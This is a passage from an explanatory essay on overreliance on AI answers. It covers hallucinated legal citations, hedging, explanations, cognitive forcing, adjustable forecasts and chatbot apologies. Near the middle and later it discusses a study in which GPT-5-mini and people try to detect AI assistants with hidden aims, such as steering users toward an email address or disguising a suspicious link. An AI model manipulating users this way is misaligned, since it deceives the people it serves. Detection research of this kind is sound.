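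The database probably misses subtle errors more often than blatant ones. A quick search can expose an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the lawyer's claim. In an analysis by Social Science Space of cases up to December 2025, invented citations were the most common error, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations, perhaps partly because they are easier to catch.

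The count also includes many people who aren't lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford Law School, found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases (quoted in Willison, 2025). If that is still true, lawyers are responsible for fewer than half of the 1,492. We also can't turn the count into a rate of overreliance, because no one knows how many court filings used AI and got every citation right.

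Users still need to check the output of specialist AI tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found AI tools made for legal research gave false or misleading material 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up documents before answering.

### Trust, convenience and habit

The students and the lawyers behaved much like the people in the experiments who accepted wrong answers from a chatbot. Some also checked AI's answers by asking AI again, as some people did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. A few students turned to a second model, and the trademark lawyer relied on three rounds of AI review, although another AI system can repeat an error as well as catch it.

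The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Several students blamed their deadlines for how much they relied on AI, and one said that a lighter workload later gave them time for research. Yet the time limit in Shaw and Nave's second study didn't seem to make people accept more wrong answers. Perhaps time matters more when checking takes hours of study than when it takes a minute of thought. The students may also have found it easier to blame their deadlines than themselves.

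In real use, it is especially hard to tell why someone relied on a wrong answer. The student who answered "Cross your fingers" relied on AI without being confident it was right. The student whose team thought the AI knew more than they did said they saw no reason not to trust it, yet both students could have ended up with the same faulty code. The trademark lawyer might have believed the AI review had caught every fake, wanted to save two hours, or filed the brief the way he always did.

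A law firm could distinguish between trust, convenience and habit by asking its lawyers, just before they file a brief, how likely they think each unchecked citation is to be real. A lawyer who said 99% would be relying on the AI because she trusted it. One who said 70% and filed anyway would be putting convenience first, and one who had never thought about it would be acting out of habit.

Even the first lawyer would have good reason to check. If each of 60 citations has a 99% chance of being real, and the errors are independent, there is a 45% chance that at least one is fake.

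## Experiments on designs meant to match trust to accuracy

The lawyer with 60 citations could save most of her checking time if her software told her which few were doubtful. Designers have tried several ways to give users this kind of help. But a design that only makes people more suspicious will lower overreliance and raise underreliance. To improve people's final answers, it has to steer them away from the machine's answers on the questions it gets wrong.

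Users should reject a chatbot's answers on the questions where they would do better alone. Suppose 40% of the answers that carry a warning are right. The warning can help an expert who would get 60% of those questions right without the chatbot. But it can harm a beginner who would get only 20% right, by leading them to reject answers that are more accurate than their own.

### Saying how sure the machine is

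Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it opened with "I am certain it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". These figures are all multiples of four, as they would be if 25 people had judged each phrase, so the gap between "fairly" and "pretty" may be due to chance. People also relied on the answer only 4% of the time after "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's", although a speaker who isn't 100% sure might still be 95% sure.

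In "I'm Not Sure, But...", a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people were less likely to rely on a system's wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty, though the effect depended on the phrasing (summarised in Welzel and Vincent, 2026, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*).

Hedging a right answer can lead people to reject it, so the overall result depends on which answers are hedged. Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 questions, and people accept 90% of its plain answers and 4% of its hedged ones. As in the earlier worked example, assume that people who reject a wrong answer always choose the right one instead, and that people who reject a right answer always choose a wrong one.

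| Answers with a hedge | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 74 |
| 15 wrong, 5 right | 26% | 15% | 83 |
| 15 wrong, 15 right | 26% | 26% | 74 |
| 15 wrong, 30 right | 26% | 42% | 61 |

When the system hedges 15 of its wrong answers, overreliance falls by the same amount no matter how many correct answers it also hedges. But people end up with more correct answers only if most of the hedged answers are wrong.

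This requires a system that can estimate when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested how well the confidence of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, separated its right answers from its wrong ones. It did so fairly well on 191 questions from eight sources, where a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. On 306 conversations in which the model had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. Hedges based on this confidence would not help anyone catch a deceptive assistant, however they were worded.

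Hedges may also have less effect outside the laboratory. In the chat records that Biswas and Lin studied, users were only slightly more likely to check an answer if it expressed uncertainty. Answers in everyday use can run to several paragraphs, and users may skim past the one with the hedge. People may also learn to ignore hedges if most hedged answers turn out to be right, as operators learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

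### Explanations and sources

An explanation can help users judge an answer, or it can just make the answer more convincing. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, which reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note that people can take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining what it says.

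Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make answers easy enough to check. As Welzel and Vincent describe the argument, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation stops them from accepting answers blindly only if it makes checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

For example, anyone can check an explanation of the bat-and-ball puzzle in seconds by adding up the two prices. An explanation of why symptoms point to one disease rather than another might be just as clear, but most patients couldn't check it without medical training. The 2021 and 2023 findings are compatible if Bansal's participants saw explanations that were hard to check.

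In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues compared the effects of explanations and clickable sources. According to Welzel and Vincent, explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while sources made people more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Designers want the effect that sources had, but users need time to open and read them.

The source also has to support the answer. In Oumi's test, the pages linked from Google's AI summaries often didn't, even when the answer was correct. Readers who checked those links would have had some reason to reject a correct answer, so poor sources can increase underreliance among people who check them.

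### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing adds an interface step that makes users think before they can accept the machine's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested several such steps with AI advice, including one that made people choose whether to see the AI's suggestion. The steps reduced overreliance, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating and cumbersome. Hiding the suggestion could also increase underreliance, because people who never ask for it miss the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

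Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on longer work. They had 214 people each review five pieces of AI writing, such as a summary of a news article and a report on product reviews. Each piece came with a plan listing the steps the AI would take. They planted an error in three of the five plans (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and it carried over into the writing.

Before giving feedback on the draft, some participants had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. Others had to name the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. Some did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The researchers then used the written feedback to identify who had accepted a faulty draft and who had rejected a sound one.

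Overreliance was significantly lower after the question about assumptions than after the "what if" question. But no group differed significantly from the control group, so this comparison doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the assumptions question reduced overreliance. Underreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the control group, but these differences could be due to chance.

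A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback and the "what if" group the least, and people were more accurate on sound drafts than on faulty ones. The adjusted analysis reverses both the order of all four groups and the difference between sound and faulty drafts. These reversals would appear if someone had accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback. If so, the adjusted analysis is evidence that asking the assumptions question leads to more accurate feedback than asking no question; otherwise, it is evidence that the question makes feedback less accurate.

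The exercises did not seem to take much effort, since overall workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. People rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either alone, although the combination did not clearly improve their judgement. One of the 12 people the researchers interviewed separately complained that the "what if" question "interrupted my thought process".

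All participants, including the control group, had to write feedback and knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus. This may have made the control group unusually careful. Someone who just wants to send off a draft at work might benefit more from an enforced pause, or might click through it without thinking.

Welzel and Vincent took a gentler approach by building a text editor that shows writers, as they work, how similar their text is to an AI's suggestion. It seemed to make the four students who tried it more aware of what they were borrowing. Four people are too few to show whether the editor affects overreliance, and copying a suggestion isn't overreliance if the suggestion is correct.

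### Telling people where the system fails

The chatbot described earlier is right on 95% of geography questions and 45% of tax questions. A user who accepts all its answers will get 70% of an even mix right. If she could answer 60% of the tax questions correctly herself, and knew the chatbot was less accurate on tax, she could accept only its geography answers and get 77.5% right. Hearing that the chatbot is right 70% of the time would not help her much, because she still wouldn't know which answers to reject.

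Xu and colleagues found a pattern that such a description could include. They showed people and GPT-5-mini tutoring conversations in which an AI assistant sometimes had a hidden aim. The cases that only the people got right involved social manipulation, such as steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while those that only GPT-5-mini got right involved technical threats, such as a suspicious link disguised as an educational resource. Someone who knew this could overrule the model about manipulation and defer to it about links. But Xu and colleagues noticed the pattern only when they examined the disagreements afterwards, and they didn't test whether telling people about it would improve their decisions.

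In Dzindolet's experiment with the camouflaged soldiers, students who learned why the aid might err relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have, so such explanations call for some caution. A better description would identify which answers to doubt. Researchers could test this by telling some users about a topic on which the system is less accurate and others about a harmless quirk. If the description works, the first group should reject more wrong answers on that topic than the second group, without rejecting more right answers elsewhere.

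These descriptions are quick to read, but they go out of date. A user who learned in 2024 that chatbots miscount the letters in "strawberry", and never heard that most had improved, would now reject answers that are usually correct.

### Letting people adjust a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tackled the opposite problem, people's refusal to use a model that forecasts better than they do. They suspected that people dislike being unable to step in when they think the model is wrong.

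In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a mathematics test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Before starting, they chose whether to use the forecasts of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32% chose it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could change any 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked, 73% did.

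On average, people who could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7, and those who could change up to ten forecasts changed 8.5. Both groups forecast more accurately and earned more than the group that could not change any forecasts, because more of them used the model.

People's adjustments often make a model's forecasts worse, but limiting the adjustments limits how much worse the forecasts can get. If someone moves the forecasts by 4.7 percentiles on average, her average error can't exceed the model's by more than 4.7 percentiles. In a later study in the same paper, the size of the permitted adjustment didn't affect how many people chose the model, so a designer could set a tight limit and lose few users.

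Control also seems to make people more forgiving of a model's errors, and so to counter algorithm aversion directly. In the last study, people who could adjust the forecasts did not lose confidence in the model after seeing it err, and were more willing to go on using it.

However, the chance to adjust a model's forecasts might be just as attractive when the model forecasts worse than its users, and relying on it would then make their forecasts worse. Dietvorst and colleagues offered people a model that was worth using, so they tested whether the feature keeps people from relying on a model too little. An experiment that offered some participants a bad model could show whether the same feature makes people rely too much. The question matters for chatbots because users can edit anything a chatbot writes, and someone who changes a few words in a draft may feel that she has checked it.

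### Two answers, or part of the question

Another option is to change what the machine gives the user. Xu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on 122 hard questions from several fields, on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model's main answer was right for 46 and wrong for 76.

One group of participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before answering. For another group, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them, and participants helped with those where its answers were uncertain. The model then combined the results into a final answer. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

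| | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People working without AI help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown the top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| People helping with subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Their overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the 37.7% the model scored alone.

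When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its two suggestions 61.0% of the time. Of those adopted answers, 22.0% were right, presumably because the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct, so the rate of overreliance, meaning adoption of a wrong suggestion, was about 48%. People also tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right, which defeats much of the purpose of showing two. When the model was right, 39% of people's final answers were still wrong, so underreliance was also common.

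Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's answers caused overreliance, but their figures support a weaker claim. People who saw wrong suggestions did no worse than people who saw none, so on average the suggestions neither helped them catch the model's errors nor made them miss errors they would otherwise have caught. Accuracy had little room to fall, since people working alone got only 19.3% of these questions right. The 12-point gap between the two gains is also uncertain, because the reported margins of error imply that it could be about 14 points higher or lower.

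Subtasks avoided the imbalance only because they had little effect in either case. Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the model less because they answered the subtasks without seeing its answers. This explanation is doubtful, since they also describe the interface as displaying the model's proposed answers.

The overall figures for subtasks also obscure a score of 0% on the conversations with possibly deceptive assistants. If an assistant was talking about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Without those conversations, subtasks raised accuracy from about 25% to 31%, compared with 33% for the top two answers. Leaving out a method's worst results makes it look better, but here the method has a clear fault that designers might be able to fix.

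The suggestions worked best when they made checking easier. A participant with a long passage to read could take a suggested answer and look for the sentence that confirmed it. On tedious problems, such as deeply nested true-or-false expressions, people seemed to use the suggestions to avoid the work. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' view that people check an answer when checking takes little effort.

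### Apologies

Chatbots apologise readily when users point out a mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of apology. A rote apology was only "I'm sorry" and the correction. An explanatory apology added the cause of the error, and an empathic one acknowledged the trouble the error might have caused.

The 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, the chatbot told her the wrong time for a reservation because it had ignored her time zone. In another, it cited a paper that didn't exist, and in a third, it suggested nursing or teaching because she was female. Participants saw pairs of apologies and chose the one they preferred in each pair.

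Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall. After the biased career advice, however, they preferred empathic ones, and some thought the explanation sounded like an excuse. They had no clear preference after the invented paper. Rote apologies ranked last, although people who chose them often liked their brevity.

The experiment doesn't show whether any of these apologies restores trust. Participants said which apology they preferred, but the researchers compared their answers about future trust by type of error, not by type of apology. People were more willing to trust the chatbot again after the wrong time than after the invented paper or the biased advice. One person wrote of the invented paper, "I wouldn't be angry at the chatbot because it's one mistake", but added that they probably wouldn't use it again.

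If an apology does restore trust, the restored trust may not be warranted. The user in the earlier example rightly lowered her estimate of a program's chance of success from 86% to 83% after one more failure. If the program apologizes after every error, the apology gives her no information about its next answer, so she has no reason to return to 86%. But if someone else decides after one error that the program is useless, an apology that made him give it another chance would improve his calibration, even though it was no evidence of accuracy.

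An apology can also help the person receiving it work out what went wrong and adjust their expectations, as Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Apology*, a review of research on the subject. When the chatbot says it ignored the time zone, Alice learns to check times when she travels, but she has little new reason to doubt local bookings. Her trust should fall for that kind of task and stay much the same for others.

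In the experiment's story, a chatbot invented a paper, then explained that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. It offered a new citation, and Alice replied, "Yes, that sounds right." The second citation was fine, but if Alice had taken the explanation seriously, she would have looked the citation up. An honest explanation of why a machine errs should often lower trust, and a company that uses apologies to keep its customers may not want that.

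Some research suggests that regained trust depends more on an agent's manner than on its accuracy. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Song in which humanlike agents restored trust better when they blamed themselves, and machinelike agents when they blamed circumstances. If two agents made the same error and were equally likely to repeat it, their appearance gave people no reason to find one excuse more reassuring than another.

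Harland and colleagues mention a more encouraging study from 2017, in which an apology restored an agent's likeability but only partly restored how intelligent it seemed. This may be about the right outcome when a machine really did make a mistake, because people can be friendly towards it and still be careful about its answers.

Ashktorab and colleagues review research finding that robots seem more capable when their apologies include a plan to fix the problem. That impression is justified only if the machine carries out the plan. For example, a chatbot that promises to remember a user's corrected time zone shouldn't gain trust if it loses the correction when the conversation ends.

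### Jokes

Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) report in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* that studies of service robots suggest a humorous response to a failure can improve people's attitudes. They have designed an experiment to test whether jokes also help restore trust, but have not yet published results.

Researchers plan to recruit 160 people to work online with a simulated warehouse robot. The robot will bring numbered boxes, and participants will confirm or reject each one. It will then make either a minor error (a late delivery that loses a few points) or a serious one (a wrong box that loses more), and apologise in either an ordinary or a humorous way. The researchers expect the humorous apology to restore more trust than the ordinary one after a minor error, but to lose its advantage or even backfire after a serious one. This prediction fits McGraw and Warren's theory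 of humour, under which a joke about an error should be less funny when the error did real harm.

The two errors differ in kind as well as seriousness, which could complicate the result. In Violette and colleagues' experiment, people lost more confidence in a robot arm that froze than in one that picked up the wrong object. A late box might therefore lower trust more than a wrong box, even though it loses fewer points. Every participant will also receive an apology, so the experiment can show which kind of apology works better, but not whether either works better than no apology.

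The planned measures are all questionnaires, but because participants confirm or reject boxes, the researchers could also count how many wrong boxes people accept after the joke. If people who heard the joke accepted more wrong boxes but no more right ones, the joke would have restored unwarranted trust. If they only liked the robot more, as people did with the faulty NAO, the joke would be harmless.

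### Showing people errors on purpose

If people rely on wrong answers because they rarely notice them, a program could show users examples of its mistakes. For example, when someone first opens it, it could present a few sample answers and reveal which are wrong. This would take a few minutes.

Dietvorst's earlier studies tested something similar with practice rounds. Seeing the admissions model make mistakes made people's estimates of its accuracy more realistic, but also made them less willing to use it, even though it was more accurate than they were.

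Shaw and Nave's third study combined feedback with payment and had a better result. Exposure to errors may work best when people can apply what they learn one answer at a time, as they could in that study. The study in which people who could adjust a model kept their confidence in it after it erred is also consistent with this.

Designers would also have to decide how many errors to show. Suppose a program is right 90% of the time and shows each new user 20 typical answers. About one user in eight will see no errors, and about as many will see four or more and may conclude that the program is wrong at least a fifth of the time. Showing everyone ten right and ten wrong answers would teach them more about what errors look like, but it would suggest that the program is wrong half the time. Designers could state the real accuracy next to the examples, although people may remember the examples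 better than the number.

Useful examples of a program's errors would be ones that most people miss, on the kinds of tasks the user will bring to it. Viral blunders would teach little, because people would have caught most of them anyway.

An experiment could show some people 20 answers with hidden errors, along with the corrections, show others 20 viral blunders, and give the rest no examples. Everyone would then answer new questions for money with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. The training would have worked if the people who had studied hidden errors rejected more of the wrong answers than the others, without rejecting more of the right ones. The researchers should test everyone again a month later, because people who are careful right after the training may go back to accepting whatever they read.
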